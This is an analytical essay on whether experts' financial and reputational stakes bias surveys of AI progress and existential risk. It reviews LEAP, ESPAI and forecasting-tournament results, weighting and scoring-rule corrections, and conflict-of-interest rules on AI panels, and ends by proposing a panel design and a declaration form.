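Murphy and colleagues note that comparisons between subgroups have limited statistical power. With 76 people in each of two groups, a standard test has a good chance of detecting a gap of about half the typical spread in answers but will often miss a smaller one, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of working in the industry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* comes closer to dividing people by stake, because it treats AI safety researchers as a separate group, but only 87 of its participants reached the final third of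 the survey.

LEAP's groups also mix people with different stakes. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy group includes staff of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, and of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation. If their stakes pushed their answers in opposite directions, the effects could cancel out, making it look as if stakes made no difference.

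The superforecasters are a more useful comparison, because most of them do not work in AI. Their answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of the forecasts. They expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. Some gaps were large. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But the superforecasters were more optimistic about drugs discovered with AI, expecting them to bring in 45% of sales from newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

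The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a survey round in April and May 2026, superforecasters predicted faster AI progress than experts on some questions. If working in AI made experts exaggerate its progress, superforecasters should have continued to predict slower progress than they did. Asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate, the median superforecaster chose 2028 and the median expert 2030. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for artificial general intelligence, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. These questions differ from those asked in 2025, so they do not prove that superforecasters went from predicting slower progress than experts to predicting faster progress. But both groups answered an identical question in 2025 and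 2026 about AI's impact on society by 2040, and superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as experts did.

The public generally expects less progress than the experts. The median member of the public thought AI would assist 10% of work hours in 2030, compared with 18% for the median expert. Members of the public have less reason to promote AI, but they also know less about it.

### Why do lab leaders give earlier dates?

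The largest gap that Murphy and colleagues describe is between their panel and the heads of the leading AI companies, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039.

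These forecasts concern somewhat different events. LEAP's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists. A chief executive who predicts "human-level AI" has not committed to any of these conditions, and might consider the prediction fulfilled years before LEAP's definition is met.

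The paper's comparison for 2030 has a similar problem. Murphy and colleagues say the average expert sees a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by then, in a scenario that resembles some of the leaders' claims. But experts were asked to forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. An expert who was almost certain that progress would not be rapid, but who expected 23% of the panel to think otherwise, would also have answered 23%. Converting the figure into a probability of rapid progress requires further assumptions.

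Even so, the difference in dates is probably too large for definitions alone to explain. The leaders' financial interest in early dates, their inside knowledge, and the tendency of optimists to found AI companies could each account for some of the rest.

The panel's industry experts provide weak evidence for choosing between these explanations. If inside knowledge or shares were enough to produce early dates, company employees on the panel should have tended to give early dates, like their leaders. The industry experts as a group did not stand out, which suggests that something about leading a company also matters. But only 20 panelists came from the five best-known companies, and very few lab staff were willing to join. The leaders were also speaking in public, while LEAP's experts had a financial incentive to be accurate.

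### Sceptics and worried experts who argued for weeks

The surveys discussed so far compare people who answered separately, but the Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to get people who disagree to persuade each other. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject specialists made forecasts about threats to humanity, explained their reasoning, and debated in teams. By the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

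These numbers are lower than ESPAI's 5%, but ESPAI's question was broader. It included permanent and severe disempowerment, and its main version had no time limit.

In 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a follow-up called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read each other's arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Neither side moved much. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the best test questions they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

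The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction or another severe harm, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become dangerous and how quickly society would react.

A funding motive could produce a gap that shrinks at longer time horizons, because a donor has far more reason to pay for research on a danger this century than on one in the year 2900. The shrinking gap therefore doesn't rule out an effect of stakes, although people who exaggerate danger for their funders might be expected to exaggerate it at every time horizon. The sceptics also had a stake, because a superforecaster's reputation rests partly on not being swayed by dramatic predictions. The organisers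 chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common either view is.

The tournament results are also a reason not to trust people simply because they have less at stake. Murphy and colleagues report that by 2025, both the experts and the superforecasters had significantly underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters had expected even less progress than the experts.

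### Why comparisons miss a shared stake

Suppose that academics and company researchers would give the same answer if none of them had a stake. Each group's actual answer then has three parts:

group's answer = answer without any stake + shared lean + group's own lean

Subtracting one group's answer from the other's cancels out both the disinterested answer and any lean the groups share, leaving only the difference between the groups' own leans. If both groups put the risk at 5%, their disinterested answer might also be 5%. It might instead be 10%, with everyone answering too low because they would like their life's work to be safe, or 2%, with everyone answering too high because a powerful technology makes their field look important. The difference between the groups is zero in all three cases.

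AI researchers have several stakes in common. Nearly everyone on ESPAI's list would benefit if governments and companies kept treating AI as important. Many respondents also had a direct interest in the question of whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and about 70% thought it should. The survey's definition of that research included making machine-learning systems easier for people to interpret, which is ordinary research for many of them. Comparing academics with company researchers could not show whether self-interest had influenced their answers, as with the nuclear experts who wanted more money for nuclear research.

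If groups give different answers, an analyst at least knows to look for differences in their evidence, definitions or incentives. Finding no gap can also rule out a large bias. If owning company shares lowered most holders' risk estimates by a factor of ten, and academics had no similar motive, a large survey that recorded shareholdings should show a gap between the two groups. Neither ESPAI nor LEAP can test this, because ESPAI recorded only whether people worked in industry and LEAP has too few lab employees.

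To detect a bias that all AI researchers share, a survey team has to ask people outside the field, who usually know less about it. Economists and superforecasters who spend hours on the evidence are a reasonable compromise, and their broad agreement with AI specialists in LEAP is mildly reassuring about forecasts of progress. The agreement is less reassuring if the outsiders based their answers on the specialists' writing, because they would then have absorbed any shared bias.

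## Can weighting, track records or payment correct for stakes?

Organisers can keep the experts they have, rather than turn to outsiders, and try to correct the results. They can give some answers more weight than others, report a median, pay people for accuracy, or rely on the experts whose earlier forecasts came true. LEAP's organisers use some of these methods and plan to try others.

### Raking

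People with ties to effective altruism were 14% of LEAP's original invitees but 28% of its respondents. An analyst can restore the original share by giving each of them a weight of 0.14 ÷ 0.28 = 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 0.86 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.19. Suppose, as a made-up example, that people with these ties put a risk at 20% on average and everyone else puts it at 5%. The overall mean would be 9.2% before weighting and 7.1% after.

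Raking extends this to several characteristics. The analyst corrects the share of people tied to effective altruism, then the share who work at top AI labs. Each correction slightly changes the earlier ones, so the analyst repeats the process until all the shares roughly match their targets. Murphy and colleagues raked on seven characteristics, including age, experience and continent, and gave their four professional groups equal weight. In the first round, this cut the share of people tied to effective altruism from 28% to 12% and raised the share of lab staff from 8% to 16%, close to the targets of 14% and 18%.

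Weighting barely changed the results. In each of the first three rounds, the typical change in an expert forecast was zero. The largest change was a drop of 0.38 standard deviations, or about two-fifths of the usual spread in experts' answers. But these rounds covered AI progress and its effects. People tied to effective altruism probably differ more from their colleagues on extinction, so the same weights could change extinction forecasts much more.

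Raking also assumes that the lab employees who took part think like those who did not. Fewer than 30 lab employees answered, and doubling their weight doubles the effect of anything unusual about them. Raking cannot correct for characteristics that nobody recorded, such as shareholdings.

Raking corrects for who replied, not for their stake in the answer. LEAP's weights doubled the influence of lab staff, who probably have the most money at stake. That makes sense if the aim is to describe the opinions of everyone invited, but it doesn't reduce the influence of money. An analyst could instead give shareholders less than proportional weight, but this would also discount what they know.

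### How far can a minority move the median?

Suppose 10% of respondents answer 100% whatever they believe, and the other 90% answer honestly. Half of all answers lie below the median, and these all come from the honest group, so the median is the answer at about the 56th percentile of that group (50 ÷ 90).

| Share of respondents who all give the highest answer | Where the overall median falls among the rest |
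|---|---|
| 5% | 53rd percentile |
| 10% | 56th percentile |
| 20% | 63rd percentile |
| 30% | 71st percentile |
| 40% | 83rd percentile |

In LEAP, the median expert thought AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, and a quarter of the experts said 30% or more. If new members made up a tenth of the enlarged panel and all answered 100%, the median would rise to roughly 21% and the mean would rise by about eight percentage points.

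An exaggerated answer changes the median only if it falls on the other side of the median from the honest answer. If the median is 5%, an employee who believes 3% but reports zero doesn't change it. An employee who believes 10% but reports 2% can lower it, but only very slightly in a large survey.

### Paying for accuracy

LEAP's organisers offer prizes based on proper scoring rules, which are supposed to make honesty the most profitable strategy. For a yes-or-no question, a simple version is a quadratic reward:

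reward = k × [1 − (x − r)²]

Here r is the reported probability, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and k is the largest possible payment. If the expert believes the probability is p, her average reward is:

k × [1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²]

As r increases, the expected reward changes at a rate of 2k(p − r). It rises until r reaches p and falls afterwards, so the honest report earns the most on average. With k = $100, someone who believes the probability is 10% earns $91 on average by reporting 10% and $90 by reporting 20%.

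That one-dollar difference is the weakness. Suppose she also gains an amount b for each unit of reported probability, so that reporting 100% would bring her b more than reporting zero. The rate of change becomes 2k(p − r) + b, and her best report is:

r = p + b ÷ (2k)

With k = $100 and b = $20, she overstates the probability by 10 percentage points, which costs her $1 in accuracy pay and earns her $2 from her stake. The penalty grows with the square of the misstatement, so small misstatements cost almost nothing and any stake makes some misreporting worthwhile. To limit the misstatement to one percentage point, the organisers would need to raise k to $1,000 for every question.

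An employee with $10 million in shares could have a far larger stake. If she thought answering 100% rather than zero would lower the share price by a thousandth of one percent, b would be −$100. With k = $100, her best report would be 50 points below her belief, or zero if she believed less than 50%. In a mass survey, she has little reason to think her answer would move the price even that much, and this probably protects the result better than the payment does.

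Boutilier (2011), *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers experts with a stake in what someone does with their forecast. In one example, a mayor will move a ceremony indoors if the forecast chance of rain is high enough, and the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall. Suppose the mayor's threshold is 40%, the hall's business is worth $4 to the forecaster, and k is $100. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 25%, reporting 40% costs him $2.25, so he lies. If he believes it is 15%, the same lie costs $6.25, so he tells the truth.

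Thresholds for acting on catastrophic risks would probably be much lower, which would make lying cheaper. If a government would act only on an estimate of at least 5%, an expert who believes the risk is 8% could report 4% at a cost of 16 cents.

Boutilier's remedy is to subtract from the expert's payment whatever she gains from the decision. This makes honesty her best strategy again, but the organiser has to know what she gains. If the organiser can only place each possible gain within a range of $1, the expert may still profit by up to $2 from lying. She may also refuse to take part if she expects to lose money, which would bring back the problem of who replies. Keeping the decision rule secret reduces the temptation to lie but doesn't remove it.

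The organisers of an AI survey would need to know each respondent's shares, job prospects and funding, and then charge them for any benefit. Boutilier's model is more useful for choosing experts. It favours people whose own interests in the decision are small or match the decision-maker's.

Payment can distort answers even when nobody has an outside stake. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a quadratic reward with a maximum of 100 pays only 43.75 to someone who honestly gave 75% to an event that did not happen. Reporting 50% guarantees 75, which a cautious person may prefer. The same caution would push a low estimate of catastrophe upwards. Large prizes for the top performers can instead encourage forecasters to give more extreme answers, as Murphy and colleagues note.

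An ordinary scoring rule gives experts an incentive to report a zero probability of extinction, whatever they believe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes the same problem for an employee who estimates the chance that her firm will go bankrupt and will get paid only if the firm survives. An expert on extinction can likewise collect only if humanity survives. In that case her reward is k(1 − r²), where r is the probability of extinction she reported and k is a positive constant, so the reward is highest when r = 0.

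### Paying experts to predict each other

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. One alternative, described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), is to reward forecasters for how closely they match another group's forecasts. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if forecasters all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice.

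Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with answers they could check. They recruited 1,284 people online and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One was scored on how well they predicted other forecasters' forecasts (reciprocal scoring), one was scored against real outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and one was a control group. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the control group.

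The experiment was an easier test than an expert survey would be. Lehmann points out that participants had to predict superforecasters, whom they could reasonably expect to know more than they did. Two groups of AI researchers predicting each other would have less reason to treat the other group's answer as the truth. Some of the benefit may also have come from extra research, which either incentive gave people a reason to do.

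Reciprocal scoring corrects fairly well for one person's stake. If only one panellist owns shares, she earns most by reporting what her disinterested colleagues will say. But if everyone on the panel owns shares, privately believes the probability is 10%, and expects the others to say 2%, anyone who reports 10% loses money. The payment then rewards the shared distortion, which can't be detected from the scores.

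These rewards can also discourage people from revealing what only they know. In Lehmann's example, someone recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture and gets paid if her label matches another person's. She will write "lynx", because the other person probably can't tell which kind of lynx it is. A lab employee who has seen an unreleased model do something remarkable has the same reason to ignore it in her answers, even though her inside knowledge may be the main reason for inviting her.

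Predictions about colleagues are also hard to interpret, as with LEAP's question about how many panellists would call AI progress "rapid" in 2030. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress, and thinks 90% of the panel would choose that description if it happened and 20% would if it didn't. She should predict that 27% of the panel will choose it (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%), which is nearly three times her own probability of rapid progress.

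In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, the blogger titotal thought many respondents had probably misread the question, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had. Ezra Karger, who helps run LEAP, defended asking what the panel would conclude. He argued that a stubborn expert might call progress rapid whatever happened but could still usefully predict his colleagues' conclusion, and that organisers could score that prediction. titotal recommends also asking for the expert's own probability, which seems right. A large gap between the two answers would also show that an expert expects her colleagues to see things differently.

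Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check and concluded that organisers should not use them yet. Most are hard to explain, and the evidence that they work is weak. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better than the truth. Players who received a flat fee were more honest.

Experimenters have had more success with a simpler approach, telling people that honesty will earn them the most without explaining the formula. Weaver and Prelec asked participants which names they recognised, included some invented ones, and in some experiments paid a small bonus for every name they said they recognised. The bonus made people claim to recognise more invented names, but telling them that honesty paid best removed almost all of this effect.

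This is encouraging, because the bonus was a stake that pushed answers in one direction. But it was small, and participants had no strong feelings about the names. The promise that honesty pays best may also be false, because it holds only if everyone else is honest too. AI researchers could look up the formula and find this out. Lehmann also assumes throughout the review that respondents care only about the reward and not about what the organiser does with their answers, which isn't true of experts with a stake in the result.

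### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values: a low one that she thinks the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

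On 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer fall below her range, one above it, and nine in each half. The analyst calculates how likely such an expert would be to miss these targets by at least as much as the real one did. If two answers fall beyond each end of the range, that probability is about 0.62. If four do, it is about 0.006. The analyst multiplies this probability by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't gain weight by giving uselessly wide ones, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is too poor. With equally narrow ranges, an expert with two misses at each end would get about 100 times the weight of an expert with four.

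Bamber and colleagues, including Cooke, used the method in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They asked 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would add to sea levels. For 2°C of warming, the combined median for 2100 was 26 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 81. For 5°C, the figures were 51 and 178. Nobody could check those answers in 2019, but the test questions gave the team some evidence about whose stated uncertainty to trust.

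Klügel, the plant employee who criticised the Swiss earthquake study, wanted experts' judgments tested against known observations for much the same reason. Such a test does not depend on anyone's reputation, and experts cannot improve their scores by agreeing with each other. It works well against overconfidence, perhaps including overconfidence caused by a stake.

However, the test questions usually have nothing to do with the expert's stake. An engineer at an AI company could answer honestly about last year's benchmark scores, receive a high weight, and then understate the probability of catastrophe. The weighting would give her more influence than a simple average would. On a panel of 22 with equal weights, one person who lowers her answer from 10% to 2% lowers the mean by about 0.4 percentage points. If she has half the total weight, she lowers it by four percentage points.

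### Are accurate forecasters right about the long run?

Performance weighting works only if people who forecast well on the test questions also forecast well on the questions that matter. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which partly tests this. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about both the next few years and the next century. By 2025, the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions.

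The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks. Weighting forecasts by accuracy would therefore have done little to settle the dispute about extinction. Such weighting might still have been right, but 38 questions provide limited evidence on whether it was.

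Superforecasters and specialists had nearly identical accuracy overall. On AI, though, the specialists did clearly better, and both groups underestimated progress.

| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
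| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. They are therefore a weaker reason to prefer the specialists than four independent results would be. If the results were independent, the specialists' probabilities would make the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would.

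The weights would also depend on which test questions the organiser chose. Using all 38 would give the two groups about equal weight, while using only the AI questions would give the specialists more. That would raise the combined estimate of extinction risk, because the specialists gave higher estimates. An organiser could defend either choice, and so could pick the one that gave the answer they wanted.

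The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Specialists' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with 0.32 million for superforecasters and an actual figure of 0.01 million. Specialists also expected cheaper green hydrogen than superforecasters did, and were further from the actual price. They therefore expected faster technical progress than superforecasters on both climate and AI, but were more accurate only on AI.

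Accuracy on AI questions is hard to interpret. Someone who always predicted rapid progress, because she owned shares or loved the technology, would have looked like an excellent forecaster between 2022 and 2025. The organisers could not tell from her record whether she understood AI or had a bias that happened to match events. To find out, they would need questions on which enthusiasm leads to the wrong answer, such as those about products that arrived late.

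Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. A stake can affect a trend line only through the choice of which trend to extend, so trend lines are a useful check on experts. They are much less useful for an event that has never happened.

### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

LEAP's forecasts have had the same problem. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that this meant solving five of only 15 problems, so the jump looks larger than it was, but it still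 came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

Murphy and colleagues also asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven problems in mathematics. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of it that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

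If the proof meets LEAP's criteria, an expert who gave 10% would lose 0.81 of the maximum reward under a quadratic rule, while one who gave 45% would lose about 0.30. This single result is not enough to identify the better forecaster, because events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Some experts also gave low answers because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so their scores would be weak evidence of how well they understood AI.

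In their written reasons, many experts who gave high probabilities cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored or dismissed the statement, and one mentioned "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". The executive did have a stake, and a proof from a different company doesn't show that his own claim was right. But experts who treated his interest as a reason to disregard the claim made less accurate forecasts. His stake was a reason to look for other evidence, and AI's rapidly improving results in mathematics were already public.

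### Who scores the forecasters, and whom have they scored?

Track records can also be less informative than they look. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI models and people on the same questions, some of which come from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test had scored worse than the market prices they were given. After adjusting for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that none had clearly beaten those prices. On such questions, a forecaster could build a respectable record by copying the market, and that record would not show how good her judgment is where no market exists.

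Accuracy contests create stakes of their own. In early 2026, LEAP asked superforecasters when AI would outperform them on ForecastBench. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of the answers left out important nuance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in how people read such results. The superforecasters had a stake too, because they were predicting the decline of their own advantage. That July, the institute reported that AI models had caught up with them.

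The most useful comparison would be of how accurate company employees, academics and safety researchers were on questions that have since resolved. The institute's published results compare specialists, superforecasters and the public, and no scores by employer appear to be available yet. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the accuracy of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists as more questions resolve. If industry staff were too optimistic about company products but accurate about everything else, that would be much better evidence that their stake affected their forecasts than a simple gap between groups.

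The small number of lab employees on the panel will make this difficult. Several panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information. They are right to do so, particularly when accuracy earns prizes, but the published record will therefore leave out the forecasts their knowledge would have improved most.

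## How would these procedures be applied to an AI survey?

Weights and payments correct only some of the effects of stakes, so organisers have to deal with stakes mainly at an earlier stage, when they choose participants and assign their tasks. Three official AI bodies already have rules for this. A UN panel and the International AI Safety Report review existing research, while an EU panel advises regulators and helps them enforce the law. All three recruit from the same field as an AI survey, though none is asked to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

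### Rules of the official AI panels

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to report annually on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest as part of their nomination, and members to keep this information up to date. An earlier draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it explicitly covered potential and perceived conflicts as well as actual ones. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

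AI company employees can join the UN's AI panel. Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the forty members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The cap on affiliations limits how many seats one company can hold, but not the total held by company employees. In principle, twenty companies with two employees each could fill the panel.

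The General Assembly did not say who should check the disclosures or what should happen to a member with a conflict. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to write and apply the rules. Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the process well but also has his own position in it.

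The first dispute came with the appointments in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. The United States voted against because it thought the UN was exceeding its mandate. Ukraine abstained, alleging a potential conflict of interest because Russia's nominee managed a leading state-owned bank. The panel's website gives him a narrower job, managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank. The Assembly voted on all forty names as one list, so Ukraine could not vote against him individually. Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish the procedures.

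Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) observed in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the preliminary report, released in July, named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and included no declarations from individual members. They called this "not evidence of capture" but wanted the panel to publish every declaration and set up a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

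*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A survey question about respondents' employers would miss ties through donors.

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, relies much more on one person, the chair. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the procedures for the first report, the chair chooses the writers and decides the scope and final wording. The writers should represent a range of views, and the report should be open about contributors' interests, but no separate committee enforces either principle.

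The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* explains that a panel with members from 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU advises the chair. If these advisers still disagree with a near-final draft, they can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The procedures do not give the writers this option, so a country's nominee has a clearer right to a recorded dissent than a scientist who drafted the chapter.

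The EU has the strictest rules. Its scientific panel helps to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and can alert regulators to dangerous models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may not work for any AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other relevant interests, including those of close family. The panel's secretariat publishes the declarations and manages conflicts, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can dismiss members who break the rules. But the AI Office also receives the panel's advice, so it enforces the rules on experts whose conclusions it may like or dislike.

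The ban does not cover past jobs or donors. The European Commission lists Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, among the panel's 60 members. A researcher whose whole salary comes from a foundation concerned about AI could also join, though she might have to declare the funding.

The three bodies also overlap. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who often warns about catastrophic AI risk, chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Tucker and colleagues thought the UN report's emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrored the research agendas of some prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. Agreement among the three bodies would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups.

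### Published proposals to use expert elicitation

Researchers have proposed for years borrowing methods from other fields to assess AI risk. Rowe and Beard, in a working paper for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, recommended wider use of expert elicitation for existential risks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) suggested that AI companies use the Delphi method before important decisions, for example to ask how much delaying a launch would reduce the danger.

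Some teams have applied a version of Delphi called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the steps. Each expert first studies the material alone and gives an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the main disagreements, and the experts revise their estimates, but they don't have to agree.

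*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used IDEA to ask cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware with an AI model's help. The team showed the experts the hardest test task that a hypothetical model could solve, asked for a probability, then repeated the question with harder tasks.

This approach can require a lot of work from each expert. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one model of ransomware attacks had ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate required a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, the expert's confidence in that range, and a written reason.

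IDEA mainly addresses overconfidence and unclear wording, so organisers who want to address participants' stakes have to add rules on who takes part. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would allow each working group up to three specialists with industry ties.

### Seats on a panel of 24

The design proposed here combines these procedures with those from nuclear safety, earthquake and climate studies. Its numbers are illustrative. The panel would answer one main question: how likely is it that, by the end of 2035, an event that would not have happened without AI kills at least 10% of the people then alive? A separate question would cover permanent human disempowerment, so that nobody could report the two outcomes as one. A mass survey would put the same questions to thousands of researchers in the same words.

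As in earthquake studies, some people would argue, some would supply data, and others would judge.

| Type of stake | Argue that the risk is high | Argue that the risk is low | Supply data | Evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company job or shares | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Company support for university research | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grants from donors worried about AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Public reputation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
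| Job at a government testing body | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller stakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Each of the first four stakes is held by at least one proponent on each side. If every company employee argued for a low risk and every donor-funded researcher for a high one, the evaluators could easily dismiss an argument because of who made it. A donor-funded researcher who thinks the risk is low may be hard to find, but the search would be informative. Having equal numbers of proponents on each side would not give a fringe view half the weight in the panel's estimate, because proponents do not contribute to it.

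The twelve evaluators would be four AI academics, four specialists in economics or other kinds of risk, and four experienced forecasters. They would have to meet the EU's rule on jobs and contracts, which the organisers would also apply to donors who prioritise AI risk. Evaluators could not directly own shares in AI companies. They would work in two groups of six, because the NRC found larger workshops hard to manage. Both groups would hear the same presentations, but neither would see the other's estimates until the end.

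Separate evaluators are worth the trouble because opponents rarely convert each other, as the Forecasting Research Institute found with its worried experts and sceptics.

Nominations would follow the 1996 nuclear waste position. Companies, campaign groups on both sides, science academies and professional societies would propose names. Each camp would choose its own proponents and could strike up to two candidates from the list of evaluators. The organisers would then draw lots among the remaining qualified candidates in each category, which would prevent them from picking people they knew. Without the limit on strikes, a camp might remove the candidates best able to expose its weak arguments.

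### The declaration form

Everyone on the panel, the organisers and the reviewers would complete a form covering:

- jobs, contracts and consulting for AI companies in the past three years, and any current job applications or offers
- shares and options in AI companies, in bands of value, including those of close family
- large holdings in diversified funds
- grants, free computing time, and the employer's main donors, with any AI investments those donors are known to have
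- agreements that limit what the expert may say
- the expert's most recent public estimates of AI risk or timelines

Most of the financial questions come from the IPCC's form, and the question about family follows the EU's rules. The IPCC does not ask about diversified funds, but AI companies now make up a large part of some of them. Someone with $300,000 in a fund that has a third of its money in AI has $100,000 invested in the industry. That need not disqualify an evaluator, but readers should know if most of the panel has similar investments.

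The last question replaces a more subjective one from the InterAcademy Partnership, which asks academies to consider whether a candidate has ever taken a position that casts doubt on their ability to respect other views. But the Partnership leaves bias out of the statement that candidates sign, because it considers bias too subjective to judge. A list of public estimates avoids much of this difficulty, since it records what people said and others can decide what it means.

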